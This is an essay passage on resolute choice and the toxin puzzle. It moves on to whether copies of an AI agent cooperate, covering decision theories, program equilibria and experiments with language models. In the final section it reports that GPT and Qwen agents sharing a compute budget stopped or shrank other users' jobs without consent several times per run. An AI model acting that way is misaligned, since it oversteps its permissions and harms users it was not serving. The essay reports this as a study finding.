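The toxin puzzle raises a doubt about McClennen's fourth premise, that nothing can be a requirement if it leaves agents worse off by their own aims. Once the million dollars is in the bank, a person who keeps to the plan and drinks the toxin does worse than one who doesn't.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intention and planning, objected to resolute choice in "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he accepted that a person can rationally form an intention only if she can expect it to be rational to carry it out. Sophisticated choosers judge this by how they will rank the options when they act, and so they give in to temptation, while strongly resolute choosers judge it by how they ranked the options when they made the plan. Bratman thought that strong resoluteness leaves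 too little room for the person's agency at the time of action, as though she were a machine locked into its plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes the problem as restrictiveness, because such a person cannot respond to a new evaluation of her options.

Bratman proposed instead that you should resist temptation if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret having abandoned it. The man who walks past the bar passes this test because he is glad at dinner that he did. The toxin drinker fails it because the toxin has made him ill and he would have had the million dollars anyway.

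Gauthier proposed a different test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he retold David Hume's story about two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbor's a week later, and you both do better if you harvest together. Your neighbor will help you only if you sincerely assure him that you will help in return. But you are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so once he has helped you, helping him would take work and bring you no benefit. If you always choose whatever is best for you from that point on, you know you won't return his help, so you can't sincerely promise to, and you harvest alone.

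Gauthier's test for whether to keep an assurance is whether you expect keeping it to leave you better off than if you had never given one. Suppose you have promised to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. It is rational to break that promise. But if you have offered $100 for something that is worth $100 to you, you should pay, even if the seller would have accepted $50. The test also implies that carrying out a threat that has failed to deter is irrational, since you would have done better never to have made it. This reverses Gauthier's earlier view about nuclear retaliation.

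The two tests use different comparisons. Gauthier compares keeping the plan with never having made it, and Bratman compares keeping it with abandoning it.

| | Better than never having planned? | Glad afterwards to have kept the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| **Walking past the bar** | Yes | Yes |
| **Returning the neighbor's help** | Yes | No |
| **Drinking the toxin** | Yes | No |
| **Keeping the foolish promise** | No | No |

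The prisoner's dilemma is like the harvest and toxin cases. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives you 2, which is better than the 1 you would get if neither of you had planned to cooperate, so it passes Gauthier's test. But defecting would have given you 3, so you will later wish you had defected, and Bratman's test does not support cooperating. Anyone who finds it absurd to drink the toxin should therefore also hesitate to accept McClennen's argument.

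Gauthier argues that we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how a life goes, including the actions they make possible. For example, a farmer whose way of deliberating lets her sincerely assure a neighbor that she will return his help gets her crops in. On Gauthier's view, an act is rational if such deliberation recommends it, even when another act would be better for her at that moment.

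The argument for resolute choice is weakest where it moves from a good way of deliberating to a rational act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational and reels about the room begging the robber to kill them. Threats are now useless, so taking the drug was a good idea, but this doesn't make what he says afterwards rational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly denies that the rationality of intending to drink the toxin carries over to drinking it.

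Gauthier anticipated this kind of reply. He granted that the view behind it is coherent, but thought it a mistake to accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim when another account avoids this. That will appeal to people who already expect rationality to benefit those who have it. As Verbeek explains, the philosopher David Velleman thinks they have no right to assume this. Choosing a theory of rational choice by its results already relies on some standard of rationality, and the correct standard is what we were trying to discover. This is a serious objection to using the fourth premise as a foundation. It is a weaker objection to McClennen's narrower point that sophisticated choosers, who reject myopia because it costs people money, can't complain when he uses the same kind of argument against them.

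Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, offers a more recent test in the spirit of Gauthier's, on which a person should reconsider an intention in the light of new information if and only if that information would have changed her assessment when she first deliberated. This answers the charge that a resolute person acts like a machine. She would put the toxin down if she learned that it was lethal, but learning only that the million had arrived as expected would give her no reason to reconsider. The test does not answer someone who thinks that drinking was never going to be rational, because on that view the original deliberation was already mistaken.

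### Two selves and two players

McClennen moved from Ulysses to the prisoner's dilemma by treating two players much like the earlier and later selves of one person. But the earlier Ulysses has far more influence over the later one than either player has over the other. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* reports that McClennen considered the earlier self a "controlling self" and the later self not completely independent. The later Ulysses remembers making the resolution and has a character that the earlier Ulysses helped to form.

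McClennen's later work sharpens the contrast. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of the same book, he required that a person be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. When the time comes to act, Ulysses can be brought to see that planning has spared him the cost of rope and wax. A player about to defect can agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, but still point out that defecting would leave her no worse off and the other player two units worse off.

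Another objection is that a bare simultaneous game has only one moment of choice, whereas Ulysses makes his plan on one day and carries it out on another. A plan for such a game has one step, the act itself, so there is no time between planning and acting when resolve could hold the player to the plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) begins from the suspicion that commitment is either redundant, because you would do the best act anyway, or irrational, because you shouldn't do a worse one. It is especially hard to say what else commitment could be in a one-step game.

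Game theorists such as Binmore insist that if players can commit themselves, the game must include the commitment as a move. We could do this by adding an earlier stage at which the players form their resolves. If that move makes defecting impossible or lowers its payoff, it is precommitment. If it changes neither the options nor the payoffs, defecting still dominates when the players come to act, and each can work out that this is true for the other. On this analysis, resolve alone cannot make cooperation rational.

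McClennen would say that the game theorist's analysis assumes separability, because it works out what players will do at the second stage without regard to what they resolved at the first. He would be right, so the game theorist has not refuted him. But he must still explain how one player's resolve affects the other. This is easy in the sequential game, where one player moves first and sees that the other is resolute. In the simultaneous game, he can appeal only to the players' knowledge that both are rational, and he and the game theorist disagree about what that knowledge implies.

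### Whether people can be resolute

McClennen's fourth and fifth premises would matter little in practice if people could not carry out plans as he described. Psychologists have found many cases in which people prefer a large later reward to a small early one, then change their minds when the small one is close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but always spends the money on one last indulgence. She may do better to precommit by signing up for automatic deductions from her pay.

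Carrying out a plan does not show that a person is resolute, either. The same article suggests that many people in something like the toxin case would drink out of superstition, worried that they would be jinxed if they took the money and did not drink. Similarly, people who cooperate in real prisoner's dilemmas may do so from sympathy or shame.

People can make it easier to keep to a plan by not reconsidering it. Altner notes that the philosopher Richard Holton proposed rules of thumb for when it is reasonable to reopen a question. A dieter who doesn't ask again whether to have the cake has less to resist. McClennen required more, since his resolute chooser can reconsider the options and still prefer the planned one. In the prisoner's dilemma, she must also be confident that a stranger is doing the same.

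Andreou groups dilemmas between people with dilemmas within one person, as cases in which unrestrained choices add up badly for those who make them. Her Stanford Encyclopedia article on dynamic choice, revised in 2025, describes a dilemma within one person that the philosopher Warren Quinn invented. A man wears a device that can cause him pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so each step looks worth taking, but at the top setting he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain.

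Philosophers widely agree that the man with the device should stop somewhere, but they do not widely agree that it is rational to drink the toxin. Even the man's case may not require resoluteness. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman compare it to surfing the web when you have a memo to write. One more second never matters, but you have to stop in time, though not necessarily at a moment you fixed in advance. The man also has something to lose by always taking the next step, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expects the other to cooperate has nothing to lose by defecting, so the agreement about his case does not extend to hers.

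## Cooperation between copies of an AI agent

McClennen assumed that each player can tell how the other will choose. This is a strong assumption about two strangers, but it is plausible for two copies of a computer program, because copies that receive the same input and use no randomness make the same choice. Philosophers call a player who reasons exactly as you do a replica or a twin, and they were debating such cases long before there were AI agents to copy.

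### The replica and Newcomb's problem

The argument for cooperating with a replica is older than McClennen's essay. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made it in the 1960s. Howard (1988) restated it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) quote that restatement in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this argument, the other player is as rational as you are and in the same situation, so she will decide whatever you decide, just as two good students who add up the same numbers get the same total. You will therefore both get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

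In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that a player in this position faces Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had made famous ten years earlier. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

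The payoffs used here fit the puzzle exactly. Put 1 in the transparent box, and put 2 in the opaque box if the replica cooperates:

| | Replica cooperates (opaque box holds 2) | Replica defects (opaque box is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (take the opaque box)** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect (take both boxes)** | 3 | 1 |

A replica's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma plays the same role as the prediction in Newcomb's problem, because it reliably matches your choice but you cannot affect it. Evidential decision theorists therefore take one box and cooperate with a replica, while causal decision theorists take both boxes and defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ significantly.

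Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the disagreement to what a player may believe. Suppose that a choice is rational if it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. It is then rational for a player to cooperate if she believes the other player would make the same choice as her, whichever she made. This belief is logically consistent, so to call it irrational, a critic has to add a principle that she must hold fixed her beliefs about the other player's choice when she imagines changing her own. Critics defend this principle on the ground that neither choice can influence the other. The principle is awkward to apply to a replica, though, because the player has to imagine the replica choosing differently from her.

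### When copies face a dilemma

Two copies of an agent don't face a prisoner's dilemma if they have the same goal. Suppose both serve a company that values the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 4 to the company, a single defection 3, and mutual defection 2. Each copy therefore adds one unit to the company's total by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Two copies of an AI agent can face a prisoner's dilemma only if they have different goals, for instance because they serve different users. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a copy of the same agent running jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. Each copy can leave room for the other's jobs or take as much of the budget as possible. The copies are in a prisoner's dilemma if taking as much as possible gets more done for a copy's own user whatever the other copy does, but both users get less done when both copies do this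 than when both leave room.

Two copies of an AI agent are no longer alike in every respect if one is instructed to serve Ann and the other to serve Bob. They may still share a procedure, such as doing whatever is best for one's own user, and if Ann and Bob are in symmetrical positions, that procedure should give both copies the same answer. But the difference in their instructions, which creates the dilemma, could also make them choose differently.

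### Choosing the output of a shared procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two copies of an agent compute the same function, so when one imagines defecting, it must imagine the other defecting too. The only outcomes left to compare are mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 2, and mutual defection, with a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates.

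Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one correctly gives 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation. In one of their examples, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer. On the usual reading of evidential decision theory, people should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they will get cancer. Under functional decision theory they should smoke, because the lesion does not depend on how they decide. The two theories therefore agree about the replica for different reasons, since evidential decision theory relies on correlation and functional decision theory on subjunctive dependence.

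A function can have only one output for a given input, so an agent considering its alternatives has to imagine the function returning something it does not return, which is like imagining that the sum above came to 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by drawing the dilemma as a diagram of causes. In a physical diagram, the other copy's policy is not an effect of yours, and making it one would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

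A functional decision theorist would cooperate with her copy even if the dilemma took her by surprise, so, unlike a resolute player, she does not need to have planned to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such agents act "as they would have ideally precommitted to act". They include Gauthier among their forerunners but not McClennen, and they do not make this comparison with resolute choice themselves.

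Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, groups McClennen with Gauthier and the philosopher Christopher Meacham as people who wanted a closer connection between rationality and success. Greene suggests treating Newcomb's problem as an experiment. If we vary the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If instead we vary the theory that people follow, and let the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the million. In his fourth premise, McClennen also judges a principle by how well its followers do. Velleman objects that this kind of argument already relies on some standard of rationality, and his objection therefore applies to functional decision theory too.

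### Following the policy that was best in advance

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the online forum LessWrong in 2009. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum, describes it as a response to dynamic inconsistency, in which a person's wishes at different times conflict, as Ulysses's did. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it learned what it now knows.

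In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if you would have given her $100 on tails. Suppose it lands tails, and she asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays, although it can no longer win anything.

Someone who had resolved before the toss to pay might also do so. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* makes the similarity clear by describing such theories as something like "cooperating with your past self". But a resolute person acts on a plan she actually made, while an updateless agent may never have thought about coin tosses before and works out only now which policy would have been best. Updateless choice also goes beyond Gauthier's later test, which recommends keeping an assurance only if that leaves you better off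 than if you had never given one. After tails, paying leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never had the policy. McClennen required that a person be able to defend the plan when she carries it out, and it is hard to see how someone who has lost the toss could defend paying.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that choosing a policy in advance does not by itself produce cooperation with a copy. If you regard the other copy's policy as independent of yours, your best policy is still to defect. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai's theory treats consequences evidentially, which allows players to cooperate if they think their decisions are closely enough correlated.

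Choosing in advance matters much more if the agent settles on a policy before it is copied, because the policy then causes what both copies do. Suppose the agent cares equally about the two users the copies will serve. A policy of cooperating gives each user 2, a policy of defecting gives each 1, and a policy on which one copy exploits the other gives them an average of 1.5. Even a causal decision theorist would choose the policy of cooperating. McClennen's two strangers have no such common past, and in this respect the copies are more like the later selves of Ulysses. Once the copies exist, however, each can calculate that defecting would get its own user one unit more, so they would still need something like resolve to carry out the policy.

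### Programs that read each other's code

A third approach lets the players inspect each other. Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Suppose that your opponent has submitted CliqueBot, and you are deciding what to submit:

| Your program | What CliqueBot does | Your payoff |
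|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | 2 |
| **A different program that defects** | Defects | 1 |
| **A different program that cooperates** | Defects | 0 |

If either player submits CliqueBot, the other does best by submitting it too. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by replacing its program. Nobody can get 3 against CliqueBot, because it defects against any program that differs from it. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against either of them. As in the game between Gauthier's dispositions, the players cannot work out from rationality alone which equilibrium to expect.

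CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code, which doesn't change how the program works, would make the two defect. Copies that serve Ann and Bob would have the same problem if their instructions counted as part of their code.

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what the other will do, so it is not obvious that either will cooperate. The argument that they do runs as follows:

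1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The programs' system of logic is strong enough to prove step 2.
4. Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. So there is a proof of P, and both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot can cooperate even with a version of itself in another programming language. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates this result as a program equilibrium. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues designed, defects in this case and gets the 3, because before cooperating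 it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

CliqueBot and FairBot partly answer a complaint by Binmore that Barasz and colleagues quote. Binmore compared players who assume that everyone reasons as they do to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was "correct". The two programs don't make this assumption, because they check the opponent's source code before cooperating.

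A causal decision theorist can readily submit CliqueBot, because her choice of code affects what the other program reads, and so what it does. But this is only a reason to choose a program, and it would not persuade an agent to cooperate if the agent could still change its mind after being read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why players should expect each other to carry out a visible intention if they would benefit from ignoring it, and describes conditional strategies as more convincing when they are algorithms than when they are intentions. It connects these strategies to Gauthier through the philosopher Peter Danielson, who wrote a program that approximates constrained maximization and cooperates with its own copies. Barasz and colleagues do not make the comparison with McClennen, but submitting such a program looks like precommitment without the resources it usually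 requires, whereas McClennen's resolute player could still defect when the time comes and prefers not to.

### How much copying helps

Two copies of an AI agent can each expect the other to make the same choice, because both run the same procedure. McClennen had to derive this assurance from the players' knowledge of each other's rationality, but copies have it even if philosophers never agree about what rationality requires. However, knowing that they will choose alike gives causal decision theorists no reason to cooperate at the moment of choice, so two copies that follow causal decision theory will both defect.

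Real copies will often match imperfectly, because differences in their instructions, goals or information can lead them to decide differently. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers players whose decisions match 80 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so functional decision theory still recommends cooperating. A functional decision theorist defects against a player who does not share its decision procedure at all.

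Chance can reduce it too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that each copy cooperates with probability *x*, independently of the other. The expected payoff to each is

2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + x.

Anyone who could set *x* for both copies should therefore set it to 1. But if a copy knows that *x* is 0.9, it learns nothing more about the other copy's answer from its own, because the other will cooperate nine times in ten either way. Even an evidential decision theorist would then prefer to defect.

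### Experiments with language models

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when they believe they are playing against themselves. The models played a 20-round public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point contributed. Each player ended the round with 16 points if both contributed everything and 10 if neither contributed anything.

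GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half of the games, the researchers told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other half they told it, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They also told some models to favor the collective good and others to maximize their own points, and ran 100 games for each combination. In a second study, they reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who the opponent was and no longer asked for reasoning. The table shows how the average contribution changed when a model thought that it faced itself:

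| | Both collective, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the selfish models contributed more when they were supposedly playing a replica, much as Howard's argument recommends. But this effect almost disappeared or reversed in the second study, so the wording and the reminders probably explain much of it. The models also rarely commented on playing against themselves, although some remarked that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

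Of the three studies, only the third used real copies, with four instances of the same model in each game. Selfish instances of Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing against themselves. Selfish instances of Llama 4 contributed less, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. These models are now old, and the games lasted 20 rounds, which gives players reasons to cooperate that a single dilemma does not. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a current model would cooperate with a copy it meets once.

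Similar reasoning can even hurt a group whose members need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between options after seeing the same record. In groups running on a model called Sol, the average number of completions rose from 6.00 to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching choices help only because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

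Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a situation closer to Ann and Bob's. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared overnight budget that was too small for all the jobs. Each team of agents ran on a single model, so its members were copies with different users and instructions. The experimenters compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other finished work worth 30 percent of the best possible total, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

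This was not a formal prisoner's dilemma, and much of the failure came from inactivity rather than defection. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 members to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents behaved more like defectors, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, whereas defection in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the players' total payoff.

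In another test, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as paying a larger share so that others could pay less. In at least 94 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent had the request in view at that point in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs, so copies of the same model often acted on different information.

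Paliskara and colleagues improved the Claude teams' results on the shared budget by adding a lead agent. Even a lead that could only give advice helped at every team size, so the teams seem to have lacked a common plan more than the willingness to follow one.
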